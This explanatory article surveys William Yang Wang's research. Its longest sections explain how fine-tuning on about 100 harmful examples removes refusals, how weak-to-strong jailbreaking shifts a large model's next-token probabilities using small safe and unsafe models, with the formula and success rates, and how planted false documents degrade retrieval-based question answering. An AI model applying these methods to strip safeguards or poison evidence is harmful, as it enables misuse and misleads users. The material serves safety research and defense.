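# William Yang Wang's research on weak-to-strong jailbreaking and language model safety

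## Who is William Yang Wang, and how does his work bear on AI safety?

William Yang Wang is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He holds the university's Mellichamp chair in artificial intelligence and founded its natural language processing group. Since 2024 he has also run ChipAgents, a company that sells AI tools to chip designers.

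His work bears on AI safety mainly through two papers, written with students and colleagues, on how easily a user can undo the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. The same group of researchers has also studied false claims, hate speech, machine-written text, and failures that occur without an attacker, such as gender bias and physically dangerous advice.

### Career

Wang earned a master's degree at Columbia University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on drawing inferences from knowledge graphs, large databases that store facts as links between things. According to his homepage, *William Wang*, he has directed the UCSB language group since 2016, has held the Mellichamp chair since 2019 and became a full professor in August 2023. He worked at Amazon from 2022 to 2024 on the cloud service Bedrock and the AI assistant Amazon Q, according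 to his company slides, *How Agentic AI is Reinventing Chip Design and Verification* (2025).

The awards that best show Wang's standing among researchers are the British Computer Society's Karen Spärck Jones Award, which he won in 2022, and the IEEE Signal Processing Society's Pierre-Simon Laplace Award, which he won in 2024. He also won two competitive American grants for younger faculty, from the defense research agency DARPA in 2018 and the National Science Foundation in 2021. By early 2025 he had published about 250 papers, and the safety studies are a small part of that work.

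### The Center for Responsible Machine Learning

Wang launched this UCSB research center with a one-day summit on October 4, 2019 (UC Santa Barbara, 2019). More than 120 people attended, including scientists from Intel, Amazon, Facebook and Google. The opening keynote was about algorithmic fairness, and the closing one was about the privacy of biomedical data (UC Santa Barbara, *Leading the Charge*).

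Who else founded the center is less clear. SEMICON Taiwan's *Prof. William Wang*, a speaker biography for a September 2026 trade event, credits William Wang with founding it and doesn't mention a co-founder. Yu-Xiang Wang, a UCSB colleague who works on privacy and on watermarks for machine-written text, was at least an early co-leader. *William Wang receives Karen Spärck Jones Award* (2023), a news page of the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning, identifies Yu-Xiang Wang as co-director in a photograph from that first summit.

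Much of the center's visible activity is bringing people together. It has held further summits, including one in 2020 on AI and COVID-19, and announced a lecture series in January 2020. A year later, the health-data company Evidation Health joined as a founding member to work on privacy in machine learning that uses personal health records. By spring 2023, the center had more than sixty affiliated faculty from across campus.

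The agenda of the UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning is broader than AI safety. Its mission statement lists fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, explainability and accountability, along with policy, law and energy use. The list does not include deliberate misuse of models or loss of human control over them, which dominate much writing on AI safety. The work on bias therefore fits the center's stated program much better than the jailbreaking papers do.

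William Wang no longer runs the center. As of June 2026, UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *Eric Wang* lists Xin (Eric) Wang as director. Eric Wang is William Wang's former doctoral student and returned to UCSB as an assistant professor. UCSB Center for Responsible Machine Learning's *William Wang* lists William Wang as founding director and affiliated faculty, but the biography on the same page still describes him as director. So do his College of Engineering profile and his homepage, where the news items stop in January 2024. The center's current listing is more reliable on who leads it. The change probably came in 2025, because an interview from that February still introduced him as director and the center had changed his title by January 2026.

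### ChipAgents

Wang founded ChipAgents, also called Alpha Design AI, in 2024. The company makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for chip design. Before a chip is manufactured, engineers describe its circuits in specialized code and test that description in simulation. Wang said this testing can take up more than 80 percent of the design cycle, in Nenni (2025), *CEO Interview with Dr. William Wang of Alpha Design AI*. The agents write and debug the circuit code, build the test programs, run simulations and act on the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*, reports three funding rounds between October 2025 and July 2026 and a total of roughly $134 million raised. The company said in July that more than 120 semiconductor firms had deployed its agents, according to Tolomia (2026), in *ChipAgents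 was raising $60 million as it expanded its partnership with Nvidia*. In October the chip company Rambus adopted them companywide, as Evertiq reported in *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI* (2026).

### What Wang has said in public

Wang's recorded remarks on risk mostly concern harms that ordinary deployed systems can cause. At the 2019 summit he said that people building algorithms should consider fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. A few months later, *How marketers are increasingly using A.I. to persuade you to buy* (Morris, 2020) quoted him on software that tailors advertisements to their readers. Wang saw "definitely ethical concerns" and said that people must be "very careful" when they use AI to persuade. He also acknowledged that automated communication could make customer service more consistent.

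He discussed bias more specifically in *Getting a Read on Responsible AI* (2022), from UC Santa Barbara's College of Engineering. He explained that a system that learns from limited historical data may pick up protected attributes such as gender, race or income and then produce biased output. Using such a system can worsen the "rich getting richer" pattern. He wanted researchers to define and measure fairness as well as accuracy, and to pay attention to transparency and energy use.

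In spring 2023, in UC Santa Barbara College of Engineering's *The Rise of AI*, Wang called large language models "even bigger than the internet" but focused on their false statements. He gave the example of a model that reads a financial statement and reports earnings of $1.5 billion when the true figure is $1.2 billion. He said that models of the time answered only about 60 percent of numerical reasoning questions correctly, so people still had to check their output. He added, "ChatGPT is a nice demo, but it can't be deployed in an actual product." Within about two years, however, his own company was selling generative AI to chip designers.

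Wang has spoken about autonomous agents mainly as someone who sells them. In *Digital Twins For Design And Verification Workflows*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion from about 2025, he contrasted two approaches. The first keeps a human engineer in the loop, which he said customers accept more readily because their way of working stays the same. In the second, engineers would let an agent run and look at the results ten hours later, and feedback from each run would improve the next. He called the second approach "a little bit more futuristic" and thought it needed another three to five years. By July 2026 he was describing the company's purpose as enabling the industry to go "beyond AI assistants toward autonomous agents". This is compatible with his earlier remarks, since a firm can work toward something it hasn't yet reached, but it puts more emphasis on autonomy.

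In Nenni (2026), *2026 Outlook with William Wang of ChipAgents.ai*, Wang also mentioned access controls, which limit what an agent can read or change, and auditability, which lets a customer trace what the agent did. Both would matter to anyone worried about agents that misbehave, but Wang brought them up as requirements of large customers.

Wang takes no position in these interviews and articles on AI regulation, catastrophic risk, or whether developers should release their models for download. He may have addressed these questions elsewhere, for instance on his microblog, which has more than 100,000 followers. His views can't be inferred from the jailbreaking papers, since someone who shows that safety training is easy to remove might want fewer public releases, might want better defenses for models already public, or might have no settled view on policy.

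### Students, colleagues and credit

Most of the studies have a student or postdoctoral researcher as lead author, and several of these researchers have since taken jobs elsewhere. Xianjun Yang, who worked on both jailbreaking papers, finished his doctorate in 2024 and joined Meta's generative AI division. Sharon Levy, whose research covered physically unsafe advice, finished her doctorate in 2023 and became an assistant professor at Rutgers. Mai ElSherief, who studied online hate speech, graduated in 2019 and became an assistant professor at Northeastern University. Liangming Pan, who worked on checking claims against evidence and was a postdoctoral researcher until 2024, took a similar position at the University of Arizona.

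These positions come from Wang's homepage, and some may be out of date. The homepage still lists Eric Wang, who received his doctorate in 2020, at UC Santa Cruz, but he now holds a position at UCSB and is head of research at the company Simular.

Author order shows roughly who did what. In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of the work and is often a doctoral student. The last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised or paid for the project. Those in between contributed varying amounts, and a footnote sometimes marks equal contributors. On the weak-to-strong jailbreaking paper, Xuandong Zhao is first and William Wang is last. Zhao was a student of co-author Yu-Xiang Wang, so the work came out of more than one research group. It would be wrong to write "Wang showed" when reporting the results of this paper or of nearly any other study he co-wrote on these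 subjects.

### How a model picks a word, and how it refuses

A language model is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token distribution: a probability for every token it knows, all adding up to one. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or one from a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If *x* is the user's request and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

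P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early choice can steer everything that follows.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate the kind of change this training makes.

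| First token of the reply | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5% | 95% |
| "First" | 60% | 1% |
| Any other token | 35% | 4% |

After training, the reply almost always opens with "Sorry". Once that word is in the text, the most likely tokens to follow are those of a refusal, such as "I", "can't" and "help". If the reply had opened with "First", the most likely continuation would have been a set of instructions. A company may put separate filters around its model, but the model's refusal comes out of the same token-by-token process as any other answer. Safety training has changed the probabilities without necessarily erasing what the model learned about locks and windows. "First" still has a 1 percent probability, so with random draws it would open about ten replies in a thousand.

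Researchers in this area call a model "aligned" or "safe" once it has had such training. Elsewhere in AI safety, "aligned" often has a much stronger meaning: a system's goals match what people want. Refusing to discuss burglary doesn't show that a model is aligned in that sense. Researchers measure how often a model refuses by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models. They also use benchmarks for other tasks, such as fact verification, where a model decides whether given evidence supports or refutes a claim.

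A jailbreak is any method that makes a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on clever wording. Others change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse, and anyone else who has the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

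What an attacker can do therefore depends on how the developer released the model. If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, outsiders can send requests and read the replies, and the company can watch for abuse. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters and run or change the model on their own machine. They can also read all the probabilities in a table like the one above and alter them before drawing the next token.

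## How can a small unsafe model make a large safe model misbehave?

An attacker running a large open-weight model can also run two small ones, one that refuses harmful requests and one that no longer does. Where the small models assign different probabilities to the next token, the attacker shifts the large model's probabilities toward the unsafe model's choice. The large model then starts an answer it would normally refuse to give, and completes it with little further steering. The attack requires an unsafe small model, and an earlier paper from the same group had found that making one takes few resources.

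### Removing refusals with 100 examples

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang et al., 2023), on which William Wang is the fifth of seven authors, fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models on 100 harmful questions paired with answers, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The models came from five organizations, included Meta's Llama 2, and had at most 13 billion parameters.

The researchers then asked each model 200 sensitive questions from three categories that they had kept out of the tuning. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of the questions before tuning and between 98.0 and 99.5 percent afterward. Tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 50 examples was enough to reach 93.0 percent, although Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the model safe.

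The test categories were new, so the models must have stopped refusing in general, not just memorized which topics were permitted. The same Llama 2 model, tuned only in English, also answered 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French.

The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. Yang and colleagues gave each model six tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense. The largest fall in any model's average was one point, and one model's average rose by 2.6. Scores on individual tests changed more. A Baichuan 2 model lost about six points on common sense and gained about eight on reasoning. The researchers suggest that safety training may have been limiting some abilities, but they didn't test this.

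They left larger models for later because they lacked the hardware. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking* starts from that obstacle.

### Why the first few words matter so much

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, began by asking where in a reply a safe model and an unsafe one differ. They posted the paper in January 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-token distributions *P* and *Q*, it is a sum over every token *y*:

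D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × log( *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*) )

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the invented burglary table in the previous section, it is about 2.67 using natural logarithms, with *P* as the trained model, *Q* as the untrained one and "any other token" counted as a single token. Nearly all of it comes from the token "Sorry". The order matters, since swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 3.07.

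Zhao and colleagues compared the safe 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a version fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They gave both models the same harmful question and the same beginning of a reply, then measured how much their next-token predictions diverged at each position, averaging over 500 samples. The divergence was high for the first tokens, then fell steadily. The models also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the reply got longer. So once a harmful answer was under way, the safe model's most likely next words were mostly the same as the unsafe model's.

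The safe 13-billion-parameter model diverged further from the small unsafe model than the safe 7-billion one did. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models resist better. Some of the gap may come from size alone, because a 13-billion and a 7-billion model would predict some tokens differently anyway.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and named it shallow safety alignment. The two papers acknowledge each other's observation. Qi's group also tested the reverse case by forcing a Llama 2 model with no safety training to open its replies with a short apology and refusal. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent, almost as low as a safety-trained model's.

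Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why safety training does little to teach a model to abandon a harmful reply it has already begun. People who write example replies don't naturally write ones that begin by helping and then refuse. In later training, the model is rewarded based on its own replies. Once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, they rarely include a harmful beginning that it could learn to abandon.

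### The rule

At each step of the reply, the attacker runs three models on the same text and combines their probabilities for every token *y*:

P_new(*y*) = (1/*Z*) × P_large(*y*) × ( P_unsafe(*y*) / P_safe(*y*) )^α

P_large is the large safe model's probability, and P_unsafe and P_safe are the probabilities from the two small models. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the small models influence the result. *Z* is the sum of all the products, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

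The invented example below uses α = 1 and has only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Large safe model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small safe model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small unsafe ÷ small safe | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Large model × that ratio | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| After dividing by the total, 0.5625 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

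The large model's chance of refusing falls from 90 percent to 20 percent. With α at 1.5, the value used for the paper's main results, it falls to about 4 percent.

The small models' influence weakens as the reply goes on. Suppose that a few words later both small models assign a probability of 0.95 to continuing the answer and 0.05 to breaking off. Each ratio is now 1, and 1 raised to any exponent is still 1, so the large model's own probabilities are unchanged. By then the reply already contains the start of an answer, and a model with shallow safety training tends to continue it.

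Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had devised the formula almost three years earlier, in *DExperts*, to make text less toxic. They trained the model in the numerator on inoffensive comments and the one in the denominator on toxic ones. With 25 tries per harmless prompt, the older model GPT-2 produced something toxic for 52 percent of prompts, and the formula cut that to about 13 percent. Zhao and colleagues cite this work and two later papers that used the same arithmetic to adapt models. Their own contribution was to use it against safety training and to explain why such a small push is enough.

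### How well it worked

The main test was AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Five models complied at these rates when the helpers had 7 billion parameters and α was 1.5.

| Target model | Without the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% |

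The paper's claim of more than 99 percent success on five models is accurate, but three of the five complied with most requests before the attack. Success on a model that already complies 92 percent of the time is weak evidence that the attack works. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the Llama 2 results, which cover only one developer's models. The starting rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Shadow Alignment* had reported a rate of only 8.0 percent for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model on its own test set.

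The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of helper. With a fine-tuned helper of just 1.3 billion parameters, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied 74.0 percent of the time. When Zhao and colleagues used a base model as the unsafe helper, with neither safety training nor tuning to comply, the success rate was only 35.7 percent. They call that rate high, but an older attack that only varies how randomly the software draws tokens reached 80.3 percent on the same model and benchmark.

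Zhao and colleagues note that the older attack's inventors reported no success when the model had its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The weak-to-strong attack reached a success rate of 98.0 percent on the large Llama 2 with the system prompt in place and α at only 1.

It is less clear how much the large model adds. The small unsafe model already complied with 96.5 percent of AdvBench requests, so the attacker gains little in compliance by using the large one. The gain should be in quality, and an automatic scorer rated the large model's answers as more harmful, at 3.90 against 3.36 for the small model's. On a second benchmark the gap was wider, at 4.30 against 3.14. The researchers also cite low word overlap as evidence that the large model wasn't copying the small one. But they measured similarity in meaning at about 0.79 to 0.87,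 on a scale where 1 is identical. The large model's answers were worded differently and were probably somewhat richer, but they were often close in substance to the small model's. None of these scores measures whether the advice in an answer would work.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the large model's next-token probabilities, which any open-weight model provides, and all three models must share a vocabulary, or list of tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack only on open-weight models. They argue that it could extend to closed models that reveal some probabilities, and that software could match up different vocabularies. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who steered a version of GPT-3 while seeing only its 100 most likely tokens at each step. But they were steering it away from toxic text and had no refusals to overcome.

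The paper presents efficiency as the attack's main advantage. Two 7-billion-parameter helper models add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model, and the attacker never has to fine-tune the large one. This advantage was probably smaller than it looked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly for less than $200 of computing. Someone who does that once can also share the altered model with others, whereas each user of the weak-to-strong method has to run three models. The method makes more sense for models so large that attackers can't fine-tune them even with economical techniques.

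### Defenses

Zhao and colleagues tried a defense called gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make example answers more likely. Gradient ascent reverses this adjustment on harmful answers to make them less likely. The defended 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept nearly all of its mathematical ability.

According to the paper's introduction, this defense cuts attack success by 20 percent. The section on the defense reports a drop of 20 to 40 points for the older attack on random sampling, but only 5 to 10 points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Since weak-to-strong jailbreaking started at about 99 percent, it still succeeds roughly nine times in ten.

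A more promising idea is to extend safety training further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and it often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training scheme that suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. Models also appear to contain information about harm that their output doesn't reflect. The experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly signaled harm, and the signal was stronger the longer the reply had run.

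Deeper training might weaken the weak-to-strong attack, because the large model could return to refusing after the small models stopped influencing its output. But if the small safe model had the same training, its predictions would differ from the small unsafe model's for longer, so the two would also influence the large model for longer. Qi's group tested deeper training against three kinds of attack on a running model, none of which involved combining models.

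### Do newer open-weight models resist tampering?

Safeguards mostly don't withstand tampering, at least when they consist of a habit of refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition improves on the earlier studies because tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. One Qwen3 model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone.

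Even under this condition, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. Larger models were no more resistant in early runs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack. Hossain and colleagues also tested seven training methods designed to make models resist tampering, and most made almost no difference to harmfulness after a full-strength attack. One hardened model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version.

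*TamperBench* didn't include the weak-to-strong method among its nine attacks, so it is a successor to *Shadow Alignment* rather than to the weak-to-strong paper. It still matters for the weak-to-strong paper because it shows that an attacker can readily make small unsafe models from recent model families.

OpenAI ran a similar test on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general ability, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Removing a model's refusals does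 not by itself create a serious danger, because that depends on what the model knows.

The strongest defense so far keeps harmful knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. A weak-to-strong attack would make a large model trained this way comply, but its answers would contain little harmful information. Yang and colleagues had put data filtering first among their recommendations in 2023.

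However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits technical knowledge better than general conduct. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the existing studies that filtering doesn't produce lasting refusal of harmful requests. They expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make them harder to undo.

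By 2026 this was close to a consensus view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards on released models "relatively easy to remove". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the model developer Z.AI, make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run or fine-tune, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

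### Should the researchers have published?

Both teams defend publishing their work. Yang and colleagues argue that malicious users could exploit the weakness in secret if nobody discussed it openly, and that discussion prompts people to build protections. Zhao and colleagues expect the long-term benefits to outweigh the immediate risk. Both teams favor releasing models openly and present their attacks as a way to make open release safer.

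Publishing a jailbreak for open-weight models risks misuse because nobody can recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the method will keep working on all of them. When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually fix it before the details come out. Demand for models without safeguards already exists. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and a pilot test by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on models altered in this way.

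The weak-to-strong paper probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. The formula had been public since 2021, and fine-tuning was already known to work. Developers have also used this line of research. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that fine-tuning removes safeguards when they explain why OpenAI tested an altered gpt-oss as well as the version it planned to release.

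Zhao and colleagues' defense is weak support for publishing their attack. They present it as proof that protection is feasible, but the attack remained about 90 percent effective against it. They also released working code. OpenAI was more guarded with gpt-oss, only outlining its method and keeping the altered model private. A paper with the formula and success rates but no code would have given much the same warning, although other researchers would have found the numbers harder to check.

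## Can false, hateful or machine-written text be recognised?

Someone who has removed a model's refusals can use it to write lies or abuse in bulk, so software that recognizes such text would be useful. William Wang and his colleagues were working on this well before the jailbreaking papers, with uneven results. Software is bad at detecting short false claims from their wording alone, but does better when it can compare them with evidence. Detectors of machine-written text can be almost perfect on familiar material but close to useless on anything else.

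### Judging a statement by its wording

In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) introduced LIAR, a benchmark of 12,836 short political statements from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact, mostly dating from 2007 to 2016. PolitiFact's editors had rated each statement on a six-step scale: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. The two earlier public collections of this kind held 221 and 300 items, too few to train a model on.

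Wang trained several programs to predict the rating. The best one using only the statement was right 27.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for always guessing the most common rating. Adding facts about the speaker and the setting, such as party, job and past ratings, raised accuracy to 27.4 percent. Wang calls this kind of gain significant, but it amounts to about five more correct answers out of 1,283, and on a separate validation set the same facts lowered accuracy from 26.0 to 24.7 percent. Predictions that relied on a speaker's past ratings would also depend more on who made the claim than on the claim itself.

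The scores are low partly because the scale has six steps, and rating a false statement "barely true" counts as a complete miss. The bigger problem is that the programs had no evidence. One statement in the collection is Donald Trump's claim that America's gross domestic product is never below zero. PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire" because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. Neither a program nor a human reader could know that from the sentence alone. Later programs that used only the text did only somewhat better. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists three further results, the best of which is 34.5 percent.

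### Checking claims against evidence

Fact verification adds the missing evidence, which in *TabFact* (2019) is a Wikipedia table. Chen, Wang and colleagues paid workers to write true statements about these tables and then to rewrite true statements as false ones. The workers had to keep the style and length and couldn't simply add "not", so that a model would have to use the table to tell true from false. The dataset contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 tables. The researchers tested one model that processed the table as ordinary text and another that turned the statement into a small program and ran it on the table. The two models were about equally accurate, and both were far less accurate than people.

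Labeled claims like these are expensive, and a checker for medical papers needs different ones than a checker for news does. *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (2021) describes how to produce them automatically by generating questions from a piece of evidence and turning those questions into claims. The researchers trained a checker on 100,000 generated evidence-claim pairs for each type of claim, which greatly reduced the need for human labels.

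### Breaking a claim into steps

Many claims need more than one piece of evidence. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, use the example "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in Canada". Probably no web page confirms or denies that sentence as a whole. Their system, ProgramFC, has a language model write a short program that splits it up:

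| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify "James Cameron was born in Canada" | True |
| 2 | Answer "Who is the director of the film Interstellar?" | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada" | False |
| 4 | Are steps 1 and 3 both true? | False |

Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, writes the program after seeing 20 examples of claims and their programs. A second model, Google's FLAN-T5, answers the questions and verifies the simple claims. The last step is plain logic and needs no model. Codex can also write five different programs for the same claim, in which case the majority verdict is final.

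The table below gives results when the system receives the right evidence. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims, and guessing gives about 50. The HOVER benchmark groups its claims by how many linked pieces of information they require. FEVEROUS-S is a second set of Wikipedia claims.

| Claims | FLAN-T5 alone | Best rival | ProgramFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two links | 73.7 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
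| HOVER, three links | 65.7 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| HOVER, four links | 58.1 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| FEVEROUS-S | 90.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 |

The paper reports average gains of 10 to 15 percent on HOVER, but those averages include rivals that barely beat guessing. ProgramFC beats the best rival by about three points on the hardest claims and loses to it on the easiest. The comparison with FLAN-T5 alone is more informative, because the same model does the checking in both cases. In that comparison, splitting up the four-link claims adds almost nine points.

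When ProgramFC had to find its own evidence in Wikipedia, its lead on four-link claims shrank to half a point. The steps still improved the search. Christopher Nolan's name isn't in the original claim, so a search using the claim's wording may never find his birthplace, but ProgramFC can search for it once step 2 has produced his name.

A person can also read the program to see where an error occurred. Pan and colleagues had people examine 300 wrong verdicts. For two-link claims, 71 percent of the programs were correct but were carried out incorrectly. For four-link claims, 77 percent of the programs were faulty, usually because Codex had connected the parts of the claim incorrectly.

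The benchmark claims are also easier to split than many real ones, because their wording shows where the parts are. But to judge "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", a checker must work out that the relevant facts are two dates. Codex struggled with claims like that in early trials. ProgramFC also takes four to five times as long to run as FLAN-T5 alone, and a later comparison, *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024), found only a limited advantage on scientific claims.

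### Leaving the logic to a solver

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) took the same division of labor further. Its language model only translates a problem into formal notation. A solver, a conventional program that follows fixed logical rules, then works out the answer, so the reasoning is sound if the translation is correct. Suppose five books stand on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. The model represents each book's position as a number from 1 to 5 and writes *blue* > *yellow*. It translates the other clues in the same way, and the solver finds the arrangements that satisfy them all.

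Across three OpenAI models and five benchmarks, Logic-LM's accuracy was on average 39.2 percent higher, in relative terms, than when the model answered directly, and 18.4 percent higher than when it reasoned step by step in ordinary language. On one set of ordering puzzles, GPT-4 scored 71.3 percent directly, 75.3 percent step by step and 87.6 percent with Logic-LM. But on a set of simpler deductions, step-by-step reasoning scored 98.8 percent and Logic-LM 83.2 percent.

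The system's weak point is translating problems for the solver. On problems from the American law school admission test, the solver could run only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's translations. For the rest, the system fell back on step-by-step reasoning. Pan and colleagues let the model revise its notation using the solver's error messages, which raised the share that ran to 39.8 percent. But error messages can't expose a translation that is valid but wrong. In one case GPT-4 confused "above" with "below", so even correct deductions by the solver would rest on that mistake. Among the translations that ran, accuracy was about 60 percent before revision and slightly lower after it.

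### When models supply the falsehoods

A checker that relies on outside evidence can fail when that evidence is false, and language models can add false text to it, sometimes without anyone intending this. Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 neutral openings such as "The Earth is" on 17 subjects of well-known conspiracy theories. They collected 20 continuations for each and had people judge whether the text presented a theory as true. The largest of three versions did so in nearly 10 percent of cases, and the smallest in just over 1 percent. GPT-2 had no safety training, so these rates are a poor guide to current chat models, but they suggest that a larger model can learn more falsehoods from its training text.

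*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), another study from Wang's group and its collaborators, also covers deliberate falsehoods. It examines systems that answer questions by searching a large collection of text and reading the passages they find. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write a false document for each of about 3,000 questions, half answerable from Wikipedia and half about COVID-19 news. One question was what minimum effectiveness Anthony Fauci hoped for in a COVID-19 vaccine. The true answer was 70 percent, but the answer given in the false documents was 50 percent.

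They produced the documents in four ways and tested four systems. The table gives the percentage of Wikipedia questions that the strongest and weakest systems answered correctly.

| Text added to the collection | Strongest system | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-3.5's own attempt at an answer, errors included | 47.4 | 28.3 |
| An article supporting a chosen false answer | 42.3 | 22.6 |
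| A real article altered to support it | 42.8 | 19.2 |
| The false answer restated ten times | 30.5 | 3.5 |

The paper highlights a drop of up to 87 percent, which is the weakest system's fall from 28.2 to 3.5. The strongest system lost 39 percent under the same attack. On the COVID-19 questions, restating the false answer cut the accuracy of all four systems by at least half. The systems treated ten versions of one sentence as ten relevant passages, although a human reader would find the repetition suspicious.

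The false passages made up no more than about 0.1 percent of either collection, but every test question had a false document written specially for it. The result therefore applies to questions that an attacker has chosen in advance. It doesn't mean that 0.1 percent of false text on the web would halve the accuracy of search-based systems in general. An attacker could still target a question cheaply, since the researchers estimated that a 200-word fake costs one to four cents.

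They also tried several defenses:

- **Warning the model** that some passages might be misleading helped against one kind of deliberate attack, made no difference against another and did harm against the third.
- **Voting** worked better. The system split the passages into groups, answered from each group separately and chose the commonest answer. Under the restatement attack, this raised accuracy from 23.7 to 29.0 percent, compared with 37.1 percent when the collection was clean. It also required running the model several times per question.
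- **Reading more passages** to dilute the false ones made little difference.
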